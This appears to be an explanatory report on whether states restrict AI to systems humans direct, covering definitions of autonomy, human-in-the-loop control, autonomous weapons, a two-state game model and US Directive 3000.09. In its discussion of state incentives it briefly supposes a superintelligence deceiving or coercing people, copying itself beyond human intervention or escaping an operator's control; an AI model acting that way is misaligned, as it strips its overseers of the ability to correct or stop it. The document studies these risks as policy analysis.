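# Do states restrict advanced AI to systems that humans direct?

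## What it means to permit or restrict autonomous AI

Governments make rules about how far an artificial intelligence (AI) system may act without a human directing it. The rules cover weapons that pick their own targets, software that decides on people's applications, driverless cars, and AI agents, which not only produce text but also plan and take actions through software tools or machines. Whether these rules restrict "autonomous AI" depends on what "autonomous" means. People use the word in at least three senses, and a government can permit AI that is autonomous in one sense while forbidding it in another.

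### Three senses of autonomy

An AI's principal is the person or body that it acts for and that may redirect or stop it. For example, if a company has an AI agent that buys its office supplies, the company is the agent's principal.

If the agent detects that paper is running low and orders more without asking anyone, it has *operational autonomy*, meaning that it carries out a task without a human approving each action. The company still chose the goal of keeping the cupboard full at a fair price.

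Now suppose the agent concludes that the company should have a different goal. It decides the office should go paperless, cancels the standing orders and spends the budget on tablets. This is *goal autonomy*, which means choosing or revising ends as well as means.

Finally, suppose the company withdraws the agent's access but the agent keeps placing orders. The vendor cannot shut it down, the bank cannot block its payments, and no court can find anyone able to stop it. The agent then has *independence from a principal*, meaning that no person or body can redirect or stop it, in law or in practice.

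An agent can have one of these properties without the others. The agent that nobody can switch off may have no goal autonomy and keep buying paper indefinitely, while the company may be able to turn off the agent that prefers tablets immediately. The agent that merely restocks the cupboard is *human-directed* because it pursues ends set by a principal who can redirect or stop it, even if nobody approves each order. A state can therefore allow a great deal of operational autonomy and still restrict AI to work that humans direct.

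Engineers who call a machine autonomous mostly mean operational autonomy. The philosopher Totschnig, in *Fully autonomous AI*, writes that researchers in AI and robotics use the word for a machine that can choose its course of action without human guidance, and that they take its goal as fixed. A self-driving car's purpose is to drive safely and efficiently from one place to another, and it is autonomous only in how it does this. Philosophers since Kant have meant something stronger, the capacity to decide one's own goal or principle of action. Many writers on AI risk doubt that an artificial agent could have that capacity, because changing its final goal would work against the goal it already has. Totschnig disagrees, but claims only that such an AI is possible in principle.

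Official definitions disagree on whether an autonomous system must be able to change its own goal or intended use. Under ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), an international standard, a system is autonomous only if it can change its goal or intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. The standard calls a system "automated" if it works without human intervention under specified conditions, and "heteronomous" if it operates under outside control. *Recital 12* of the European Union's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, equates autonomy with "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". ISO/IEC describes AI systems as operating with varying levels of *automation*, while the EU, in a nearly identical sentence, refers to varying levels of *autonomy*. *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry by the German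 research institute bidt, compares several official definitions and finds that ISO/IEC's contradicts others in which humans set the goal beforehand.

The choice of definition greatly affects whether a state counts as permitting autonomous AI. Driverless taxis are autonomous under the EU's wording, but under ISO/IEC's they are autonomous only if they can decide to stop carrying passengers and do something else. The ISO/IEC standard also defines an AI system as one that produces outputs for "human-defined objectives", so a machine that set its own goals would not fit easily within that definition.

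Researchers also disagree about whether operational and goal autonomy lie on one scale. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) places them on a single spectrum, from acting towards given goals to generating and revising goals. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use two scales. One is for autonomy, by which they mean acting without external direction or control. The other is for the complexity of goals, and an agent at the top of it generates its own. Two scales suit a lawmaker better, because they allow for a system that acts alone for weeks on a goal it cannot alter. But the top of their autonomy scale is a system that performs all tasks without oversight or control, which they write entails the loss of the principal's control. Their scale thus makes independence from a principal the end point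 of operational autonomy, although an agent can work unsupervised for a long time while its owner keeps the power to stop it.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper by Ferreira (2026), defines an agent as autonomous when nobody holds a mandate over it, regardless of where its goals first came from. A mandate is an authorization to act on someone's behalf, which that person can revoke. An autonomous agent still has an owner, who keeps it running and can shut it down. The power to revoke a mandate is separate from the power to shut an agent down, and different parties can hold them, as when a vendor operates an agent that works for a customer. An agent can therefore be autonomous without being fully independent, because someone can still stop it. Ferreira wants every agent to have an identifiable owner with an effective power of shutdown, and a law could require this without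 restricting the agent in any other way.

Writers often do not separate the different senses of "autonomous". *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) defines fully autonomous AI as AI that can have its own objectives and operates without responsible human oversight, so an argument against such AI does not settle what to do about a system with only one of those features. Chinese usage has a similar ambiguity. According to the *Lexicon* (2025) from DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, some Chinese terms for AI agents use *dàilǐ* ("representative" or "proxy"), while others, such as *zhìnéngtǐ* ("intelligent entity"), emphasize that the system acts independently.

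### In, on and out of the loop

Officials usually describe human control in terms of a "loop". A human is *in the loop* when they must approve an action before it happens. A human is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while they watch and can intervene. A human is *out of the loop* when the system acts and no human can intervene in time. In the purchasing example, a manager who approves each order is in the loop, and one who watches a list of orders and can cancel them is on the loop. If the orders go through at night while everyone sleeps, the humans are out of the loop.

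In all three arrangements, the agent may be buying the same paper for the same purpose, chosen by the company. The loop describes who approves actions, not who sets the goal. The Conversation's *We need to keep humans in the loop when robots fight wars* makes this distinction for weapons by separating a "policy loop", in which someone defines the rules that a weapon follows, from a "firing loop". The Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons* distinguishes three steps: defining what to attack, selecting a target and engaging it. Naval mines and anti-tank mines select and engage targets without an operator, but human programmers define the acoustic signatures they respond to, so the article calls them "two-thirds autonomous". Its example of a machine that also defines what to attack is the fictional Skynet from the *Terminator* films.

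Whether a human is in the loop also depends on which part of the process counts as the loop. *Principles into Practice* gives the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile. The pilot identifies a hostile aircraft and fires, and the missile then finds the target with its own radar and works out the interception. A human is in the loop if the loop includes the decision to launch, but not if it covers only the missile's guidance. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, makes the same point about adaptive cruise control and cites two authorities who take opposing views. James Baker, author of *The Centaur's Dilemma*, holds that a human is always in the loop because a human writes the code and chooses to deploy the machine. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, regards a human who gives only the initial order as out of the loop.

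DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Pentagon to drop the term, partly because it sets no minimum for the quality of the human's involvement. His best example is C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. The system detects and tracks the round, and an operator has a short time to certify the target before the gun fires. A former operator described the job as pressing a button to authorize the weapon, with barely enough time for a human to react. Human Rights Watch has argued that a human whose supervision is this limited is effectively out of the loop. Being on the loop can give a human just as little control. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* warns that decisions will often happen too fast for a human to intervene, and that network delays add to the problem.

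Focusing on whether a human is in the loop can also obscure the role of the people who design the machine. In August 2017 the US destroyer *John S. McCain* hit an oil tanker in the Singapore Strait, and ten sailors died. The Navy at first blamed the crew. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the ship's touch-screen navigation system had made the crew's errors more likely. DiNapoli's objection is a strong argument against using "human in the loop" as a standard for good control. Such terms remain useful for the narrower task of recording who must approve what, as long as it is clear which decision they refer to.

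### The forms a restriction can take

A state that wants to limit AI autonomy has more choices than a ban. The table applies six of them to the purchasing agent.

| Form | What it does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibition | Makes the conduct unlawful | No AI may spend money without a person's approval |
| Licence | Allows the conduct under a permit, with conditions that the state can change | Certified vendors may offer agents that spend up to a set sum |
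| Duty of human oversight | Allows the conduct if a person supervises it | The company must name an employee who can halt orders |
| Assignment of liability | Allows the conduct and fixes who pays for harm | The company bears the cost of every mistaken order |
| Procurement rule | Sets conditions on what the state buys | Ministries buy only agents that they can shut down |
| Voluntary pledge | Rests on a promise by a developer or user | The vendor promises a spending cap |

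These measures differ considerably in how much autonomy they allow. Liability forbids nothing, so a company that expects to save more than it pays in damages will let the agent run. A licence can allow machines on the street without a person at the controls, but the state retains control over the activity because it can suspend the permit. The effectiveness of an oversight duty depends on the supervisor's time and knowledge, as with C-RAM. A pledge lasts only as long as the party that made it wants to keep it, unless a contract or statute makes it binding.

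Some documents fall between a pledge and a rule. DigiChina describes Chinese technical standards for AI agents as "soft law" that is generally non-binding but that companies can use as guidance. Binding rules, such as those on recommendation algorithms and generative AI, may already apply to the same product.

### The state as regulator and as user

A state may regulate other people's AI differently from the AI it uses itself. In 2024 the White House barred executive agencies from using AI intended to remove the human in the loop for actions critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. That rule restricts the government's own conduct and puts no duty on private companies, so one cannot infer from it how the same government would treat an autonomous trading program or a driverless lorry.

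A state's own use of AI can also give it reasons to avoid restrictions. General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who commanded the defence of North American airspace, told a Senate committee in 2020 that the military had to move from a human in the loop towards a human on the loop to act at "the speed of relevance". He still wanted humans to make the decisions that ethically require a human. His testimony supports giving machines more operational autonomy, but not independence from a principal. A commander who wants a machine to react before anyone can approve its action still wants it to serve his aims and stop on his order. Military interest in autonomy therefore doesn't prove that states will let AI act independently of human direction.

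### Testing a claim of restriction

One must check five things before saying that a state restricts autonomous AI. The first is the text of the rule, because officials sometimes describe it incorrectly. Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) describes panel after panel at which US defence officials assured the audience that department policy would always keep a human in the loop. According to the article, that has never been the policy.

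Rules also differ in whom they bind, which may be every company in a country, one ministry or nobody. A rule's exceptions and limits of scope can matter more than its main provision. For instance, the 2024 nuclear rule covers actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions, so its reach depends on what counts as critical.

The fourth check is what people have deployed, because a strict rule may cover machines that nobody has built, and people may be cautious even where the rules are loose. The evidence is often poor. In its report on the November 2026 weapons talks in Geneva, the Turkish outlet Anews noted that public information does not always show how far humans took part in individual attacks.

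The last test is how a government responded when its restriction put it at a disadvantage, because a restriction that has never done so is weak evidence of the government's resolve. In 2021 a US colonel working on defences against small drones told reporters that his office had no authority to take the human out of the loop. By February 2024 the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Craig Martell, doubted that a human could remain in the loop for every autonomous decision. DiNapoli interprets this as a shift in the department's approach. It may be one, but a change in the rules or in deployed equipment would be better evidence than two officials' remarks.

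Passing all five checks shows that a state restricts the AI systems it now faces, but not that it would restrict more capable ones. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) observes that researchers' classifications include fully autonomous agents, although none is yet in operation. No state has therefore had to decide whether to keep such an agent running after seeing what it could earn or win. The lack of a law against independent AI does not mean that a state permits it, since legislators rarely ban what does not exist. Nor would an agent's escape from its operator's control show that the state had allowed it.

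Greater capability could lead governments to restrict autonomous AI, because an uncontrolled system could do more harm, or to permit it, because more is lost when the system has to wait for a human. Capability alone does not force either choice, because developers can design a highly capable agent to consult its user before every action, as Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. A state's choice would depend on what it gains from keeping humans in charge and what it loses to rivals that do not.

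## Why a state would keep AI under human direction, and why it might not

A state has several reasons to keep people in charge of its AI systems. It wants its forces to act only on orders, and it wants someone to answer for any harm. It also needs the people it governs to accept its rule, and it doesn't want to create a rival for power. But each of these motives can also lead the same state to replace people with machines.

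### What human control gives a state

Governments want a weapon to fire whenever they order it and never otherwise. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) discusses the nuclear version of this problem, the "always-never dilemma", in which nuclear forces must always be ready to launch at a moment's notice but must never launch by accident or without authority. The political scientist Scott Sagan considers it effectively impossible to meet both demands.

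Requiring a person's approval helps with the second demand. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missile launches with the "highest" confidence. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, thought the odds of a real attack were about even. He correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned.

A person who always agrees with the machine gives no such protection. In the 2003 Iraq war, crews of the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. The crews had the final say on firing, but they trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar. Army investigators identified automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, as a factor. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick that found the same tendency. People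 who monitored a task with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid failed to flag and followed its advice even when their training and fully accurate indicators contradicted it.

A state also wants someone to hold liable. The threat of a court martial can make an officer careful, but a machine has no career or freedom to lose. *Warfare* (2026), an overview of lethal autonomous weapons, lists accountability gaps among the main issues in the field. According to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the US Law of War Manual holds humans primarily responsible for attacks, and the International Committee of the Red Cross takes a similar position. The paper says this presumably requires some minimum of human involvement in the use of force.

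That minimum could be small, because a law can make a commander answer for everything a weapon does after launch, just as it can make an owner pay for every order a purchasing agent places. So the need for a liable person is a strong reason to have an identifiable principal, but a weaker reason to require approval for each action. Accountability can even be a reason to avoid human involvement, since a government that plans a crime may prefer to have no officer who could later testify or stand trial.

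Public opinion can restrain a government too. The Loop's *How precision weapons make civilian suffering the point* argues that in democracies, open media report civilian deaths, which can turn voters against a war. Democracies therefore often place precision weapons under rules of engagement and legal review, while autocrats have less to fear from elections, courts or the press. A government whose voters would punish it for a machine's mistake has a similar reason to keep humans in charge of the machine.

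But voters also punish defeat. In a study of wars between states from 1816 to 2003, reported by the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Alexander Downes found that democracies were more likely than other states to target civilians, because electoral pressure made their leaders desperate to win quickly. If he is right, limits on military AI that depend on voters will be weakest when a country is losing a war. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) notes that even autocracies must keep some popular support or acquiescence to function.

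Finally, a government may fear that AI will create a rival centre of power, which could be the AI itself. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) lists ways humans might lose control of a superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at nearly all economically relevant work. Such an AI could deceive or coerce people, or copy and improve itself until humans could no longer intervene.

The rival could also be a person who commands AI. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that a small group could use AI to seize power. Coups have always needed many soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to help. AI that could do their work would remove the need for their consent. A head of state thus has a reason to control who can give orders to military AI, but citizens have a reason to limit the head of state's control over it, since he could use it to seize power himself.

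### What it costs to wait for a human

Human approval takes time, and the delay matters more as machines get faster. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, explains this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that implies speeding up one step cannot save more time than the step takes. Suppose a trading program needs one second to find a trade and a human needs nine seconds to approve it. An infinitely fast program would cut the total from ten seconds to nine, while removing the human would cut it to one.

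In war, a slow decision can get people killed. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, described to 80,000 Hours what some Chinese scholars call a "battlefield singularity", a hypothetical point at which war moves too fast for humans to control and machines make the decisions. No war has yet reached that point. Automation can also give people more time, and Horowitz and colleagues write that processing information faster could leave leaders longer to decide in a crisis.

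A weapon cannot receive approval if it has lost contact with headquarters. The Soviet Union designed a system called Perimeter to solve this problem for nuclear retaliation. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether it ever became fully operational. Once officers had activated it in a crisis, its sensors would monitor for light, radiation, tremors and pressure from nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected an explosion, it would check for communications with the General Staff and wait, perhaps for 15 minutes to an hour, for an order to halt. Horowitz reports that, by most accounts, it would then have transferred launch authority to local commanders. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) quotes a 2019 article by Lowther and McGiffin suggesting that the US might need a similar automated response system based on AI.

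Automatic nuclear retaliation is unusual because it gives a state a reason to build something its leaders cannot stop. It may deter an enemy partly because nobody will be there to call it off. Horowitz and colleagues note that a state may automate its launch procedures, or threaten to, because it believes this gives it a coercive advantage. Even then, the machine would pursue a goal that humans had set.

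People are also scarce and expensive. According to Gwern, the US Air Force found it extremely difficult to hire and keep enough drone pilots, and there were signs that operational pressure was leading them to approve decisions without properly checking them. Human experts need years of training, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, whereas an organisation can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power.

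Autonomous weapons can make war less politically damaging for leaders as well as cheaper, according to *Autonomous Weapons And Coercive Threats*. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) explains that if machines replace soldiers, fewer soldiers die, so an offensive war does a leader less political harm. Voters' dislike of casualties may therefore push a democracy towards military robots, even if the same voters dislike machines that kill. This is a better argument for using robots than for making them autonomous, because a remotely piloted drone also keeps its pilot out of danger.

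Rivals' progress adds to all these pressures. Kulveit and colleagues argue that countries which rely on humans for defence, economic development or regulation could fall behind those that give AI more power. Caution about new technology has hurt armies before. In the American Civil War, leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading guns to breech-loading and repeating rifles that were already mature, and Horowitz cites research suggesting that their army fought worse as a result.

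But Horowitz also argues that leading in technology matters less than developing the strategy and doctrine to use it, and that the states that do so generally win in periods of technological change. A state that keeps requiring human approval while it learns how AI fails may therefore lose little. Racing also carries dangers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make war over Taiwan more likely, and questions whether humans would remain in control of a superintelligence at all.

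### Whether tools become agents

One proposal for avoiding the dangers of autonomous AI is to build only tools. Holden Karnofsky, an early advocate of this idea, explained that a tool calculates which action would best achieve some aim and displays the answer, while an agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action. Google Maps is a tool because it suggests a route and leaves the driving to someone else.

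Gwern argues that such restraint is unstable, partly for economic reasons. People want results more than advice, and a firm that lets its AI act saves a person's time and wages. His example is a form of chess in which people play with computer assistance. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later, the players mostly picked from the computer's suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

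Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can limit itself to giving answers, as a tool does, so in principle it should never do worse. It can do better when actions help it to learn. For example, a program that chooses its next experiment can learn more from the same number of experiments than one with a fixed list. *Tools want to become agents* makes a separate argument, which it describes as weaker. A tool asked for the best plan might recommend using itself as an agent, since the AI may be its controller's most effective resource.

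The claim about intelligence is open to doubt. Large language models gained much of their ability by learning to predict existing text, which requires no action in the world. Gwern himself says that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its actions, is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch, though the least bad way to learn to control something complex. His economic claim has held up better. *Aren’t AIs just tools*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that AI companies are trying to build agents because users want them and building them makes business sense.

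Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of AI agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. A state can resist that pressure more easily than a firm can. If a government requires every bank in the country to have humans approve its AI's decisions, no domestic bank loses business to another by complying. The government cannot impose that rule on foreign banks or armies, so competition between states is harder to limit.

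Even if Gwern is right, customers who want agents are asking for operational autonomy. A passenger who wants the car to drive still wants to choose the destination and to be able to get out. Gwern's examples give buyers no reason to prefer an agent they cannot stop. The more serious worry is that the power to stop an agent becomes useless in practice, because people who rely on automation lose the skills they need to intervene, and a fast system can do great damage while they work out what has gone wrong. Gwern cites the trading firm Knight Capital as an example of the second problem.

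### Why a ruler may prefer machines to officers

A ruler who fears losing power has a reason to control AI, but he may also have a reason to replace people with it. Autocrats sometimes promote officers for reasons other than merit, so that no general becomes strong enough to overthrow them. Political scientists call this coup-proofing, and it limits how well an autocrat can use his army. Horowitz argues that such regimes could use robots and algorithms to depend less on soldiers who may be unreliable. Horowitz and colleagues similarly argue that a regime that fears a coup might automate its nuclear weapons so that a few trusted agents can keep control of them.

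The same reasoning applies to repression at home. Duck of Minerva's *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (2016) points out that a leader need not worry whether an autonomous weapon will keep supporting his policies or ask for a raise. According to the post, people may still eventually rise up against rule by surveillance and terror. Whether they succeed may depend on the regime's resources, foreign aid and technology.

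This strategy works only if the ruler can control the machines. Kulveit and colleagues write that, "if successfully controlled", AI systems do not form independent power bases as human officials do. A ruler who dismisses his officers comes to depend on the AI and on the engineers who maintain it. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that someone who seized power with AI would probably make it very easy for misaligned systems, those whose aims differ from his, to take power. He would have to trust the AI and could not easily use humans to keep it in check.

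A ruler who fears a coup wants fewer people involved in operating the machines, but he still wants to direct the machines himself. His fear is therefore a reason to give them operational autonomy, but a strong reason not to make them independent of a principal.

The evidence that autocracies automate more is weak. The Soviet Union relied on a human watch officer in 1983, and even its Perimeter system, by most accounts, left the final launch to local commanders. The US and China have very different regimes, but in 2024 their leaders agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons. Horowitz puts more weight on a state's confidence that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack (its second-strike capability). States with that confidence have less reason to take risks with AI. He regards this as a hypothesis to test, because militaries have only begun to integrate modern AI into nuclear systems.

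### Losing control by small steps

A government could keep its AI obedient while its citizens lose their influence over the government. Kulveit and colleagues call the wider loss of human influence "gradual disempowerment" and think it could happen without a sudden AI takeover. They think states serve their people partly because people vote and partly because states need people's work. States that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers invested in schools and extended political rights.

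AI could make a state less dependent on its citizens. If AI produces most of the wealth, the government can tax AI profits and has less reason to invest in its citizens' skills. If machines do the work of police and soldiers, a ruler no longer has to worry that people ordered to fire on a crowd will refuse. If AI systems draft and interpret the law, citizens may find it too complex to challenge.

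Each step could make sense to the official taking it, because it saves money or helps keep up with a rival. Politicians might still make the formal decisions while relying on AI for advice on what to enact and even on what the law is. On this account, AI could become independent of human direction in practice without anyone deciding that it should. Officials would still have the legal power to switch it off but could not run the country without it.

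The best evidence for this argument comes from rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their people. Citizens who aren't taxed are less engaged in politics, and the state can use its wealth to keep the elite and the army loyal. *Position* (2026), a position paper on taxing AI use, makes the same comparison but wrongly claims that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Rentier states can pay their citizens well and still give them little say. Norway is a counterexample, since it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that institutions can survive a change in the state's source of income, at least if they are already strong. For a similar reason, the paper recommends that governments introduce a "token tax" on AI before they lose their incentive to look after citizens.

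*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticizes another part of the argument, the assumption in gradual scenarios that AI will keep progressing without interruption even as it erodes the economic and political systems around it. This is questionable because AI development needs chip factories, power stations and investors, and a serious breakdown of those systems could halt it. A breakdown would be a bad way to keep humans in charge, but it would differ from a smooth transfer of power to machines.

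### An example with two states

A simple game, devised for this report with invented numbers, shows how the reasons for and against control combine. Two rival states each choose whether to keep or drop human approval of their AI systems' actions. A state that drops approval acts faster but takes on *c*, its expected loss from losing control. For instance, a 10% chance of a loss worth 25 gives a *c* of 2.5. The table shows one state's payoff, and the other state faces the same choice.

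| | Rival keeps approval | Rival drops approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State keeps approval | 6 | 1 |
| State drops approval | 8 − *c* | 4 − *c* |

If the rival keeps approval, dropping it raises a state's payoff from 6 to 8, a gain of 2. If the rival drops approval, dropping it too raises the state's payoff from 1 to 4, a gain of 3. Both gains are before subtracting *c*, so the result depends on how *c* compares with them.

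| Value of *c* | If the rival keeps approval | If the rival drops approval | Stable result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Keep 6, drop 7 | Keep 1, drop 3 | Both drop, 3 each |
| 2.5 | Keep 6, drop 5.5 | Keep 1, drop 1.5 | Both keep, 6 each, or both drop, 1.5 each |
| 4 | Keep 6, drop 4 | Keep 1, drop 0 | Both keep, 6 each |

When *c* is below 2, each state does better by dropping approval, whatever its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both states then drop approval and end up worse off than if both had kept it. A promise to keep approval would not be enough, because each state would gain by breaking it.

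When *c* is above 3, keeping approval is always better, and the states need no agreement. When *c* is between 2 and 3, each state does best by copying the other. An agreement can then help even if nobody can punish violations, because a state that expects its rival to comply has no reason to break it.

The larger *c* is, the less trust this requires. If a state thinks its rival will keep approval with probability *p*, keeping it is worth 1 + 5*p* on average and dropping it is worth 4 + 4*p* − *c*, so keeping it is better when *p* is greater than 3 − *c*. At a *c* of 2.2, a state must be more than 80% sure of its rival, but at 2.8 it need only be more than 20% sure. Inspections are therefore most useful when the danger is just large enough to make restraint worthwhile.

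In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) consider a state that sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence in a way that threatens human survival. They argue that a race would then be a trust dilemma with two stable outcomes, one where both states cooperate and one where both race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* also treats the harm from losing control as the key variable. If that harm is great enough, a moratorium can be in a state's own interest, and the paper argues that the perceived harm is rising.

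The example implies that states will set strict limits where speed gains little and an error would be catastrophic. Nuclear launch is such a case for a state that is sure it could retaliate after an attack. A state that fears losing its weapons in a first strike gains more from speed and may accept more risk. Horowitz suggests that North Korea, or even Pakistan, might be tempted for this reason. The example also implies loose limits where rivals gain from speed and an error can do only limited damage, as in shooting down incoming rockets or trading shares.

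Better control over AI could also make human approval rarer. A reliable way to stop a system lowers *c*, which makes dropping approval more attractive. A state might stop approving individual actions because it is confident it can still direct the system as a whole.

### What the example leaves out

States act on their estimates of *c*, which may be wrong. Horowitz writes that people typically trust a new technology too much at first, then too little, and finally about the right amount. Suppose *c* is really 2.5 but both governments believe it is 1.5. Both drop approval and get 1.5 each, when they could have had 6. The opposite mistake can help. If *c* is really 1 but both governments believe it is above 3, both keep approval and get 6 each. Accurate beliefs would have given them 3 each. Horowitz similarly suggests that slightly too much distrust of a missile-warning algorithm could guard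 against automation bias. But a government that makes this mistake alone gets 1 while its rival gets 7.

The example also assumes that a state's loss of control harms only that state, whereas an uncontrolled superintelligence could harm everyone. Suppose that both states are exposed to *c* once either drops approval, and that the risk does not grow if the other drops it too. If its rival has dropped approval, a state gets 1 − *c* by keeping it and 4 − *c* by dropping it. Dropping approval is better however large *c* is, because the state faces the danger either way. Both states can still keep approval if *c* is above 2, but only if each expects the other to keep it. States may therefore need an agreement to avoid a shared danger, even one far greater than a danger that each could avoid alone.

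What states stand to gain or lose may also change. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) raises the possibility that AI, or some hidden factor behind it, will alter the political context of war. For example, if cheaper military force made wars more common, falling behind a rival could harm a state more than it does now.

Finally, a state is not a single decision-maker. Companies develop much of its AI, and a company that drops human approval keeps the profits while others may bear most of the harm, so its *c* is lower than the country's. It can also try to change the rules. Kulveit and colleagues note that the tobacco industry used its money for decades to influence public policy and cultural attitudes, and they expect companies that profit from replacing humans with AI to do the same. Inferring a government's intentions from a company's plans is therefore risky. According to *Are we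 Doomed to an AI Race*, the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, used the Chinese technology company Alibaba to illustrate the case that a race is unavoidable. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. His announcement is evidence of what Alibaba wants to build, but it does not establish how much autonomy the Chinese government would allow such a system.

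## United States policy on autonomous weapons

The United States, whose armed forces have strong reasons to want autonomous weapons, was the first country to adopt a formal policy on them. The Department of Defense issued the policy, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in November 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. The directive is an internal order that sets out what the department's organisations must do before they build or use certain weapons, and the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that it does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active role in using armed drones.

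### What makes a weapon autonomous

The Department of Defense's current directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons that an operator can override, so the term covers weapons with a human on the loop as well as those with a human out of the loop.

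A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only targets that an operator has selected, though it can still track possible targets, choose when to fire and steer itself to the target. The operator can also select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general type of target. A drone that may attack any tank of a given model that it finds in a valley is therefore autonomous.

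Whether a weapon counts as autonomous under US policy does not depend on how advanced it is. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 analysis from a Washington think tank, gives the example of the Harpy, a decades-old Israeli drone. The Harpy circles over an area for up to nine hours until it detects signals that match a stored library of enemy radars, then attacks the source. Nobody approves the attack, and the drone needs only ordinary software to carry it out.

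The line between the two categories is sometimes unclear. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one.

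A weapon's category can also depend on how its owner uses it. Anduril, an American arms company, makes a drone called the Altius that can carry out a whole mission by itself. But according to Just Security, the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision on each attack. The military can thus treat a weapon as semi-autonomous even if it could act autonomously, and a change of software or orders might be enough to move it from one category to the other.

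A newer difficulty is that one machine may select a target and another attack it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that people still apply the directive to drones and missiles, although the software that commands them can combine sensor data, assign targets and decide when to strike. The directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so a targeting program that never fires anything might fall outside it, even if every drone under its command attacks whatever the program selects.

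### What "human judgment" requires

The directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that the people in charge of them can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not specify what level is appropriate. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 US government paper that describes "appropriate" as a flexible term, because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions of the same weapon.

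In a second paper that month, the Congressional Research Service (2026) explained that human judgment in this sense requires a person to assess the situation and decide to send the weapon, which may then act without a human in the loop. The person must also determine that its use will comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025), whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive in 2023, argues that the use of a weapon can involve human judgment even when people have little contact with the weapon. In his hypothetical example, a commander authorizes the use of force, and a pilot launches an air-combat missile where the enemy has jammed communications. The missile uses a computer-vision program to find a target and attacks what it identifies, and nobody can call it back. Horowitz holds that the launch still involves human judgment because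 an accountable person decided to use this weapon in this place.

He thinks this is easier to justify in some settings than in others. An algorithm can learn to recognize enemy ships and aircraft with great accuracy, and it has few other objects to confuse them with. An autonomous tank would face far more varied situations, so he expects it to need more supervision. Judging whether a particular person is a combatant would be harder still for a machine.

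The directive requires that a weapon, once launched, complete its attacks within a period and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must stop or ask for further instructions. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, points out that the limit on area was new in 2023. He writes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the department cannot field autonomous weapons "that are unbounded in time and geography".

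This is the directive's most important rule on whether states insist on directing their AI. The directive permits operational autonomy, such as a weapon choosing which enemy aircraft to destroy, but not goal autonomy, such as a weapon continuing the war on its own initiative.

US policy is less consistent on whether a weapon may act independently of a principal. The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive applies to weapons, call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. Horowitz's missile is hard to reconcile with this principle, unless a built-in limit that ends the attack counts as a way to disengage. In practice, the military seems to accept a weapon it cannot recall if the weapon can act only briefly and in a small area.

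### Senior review and its exceptions

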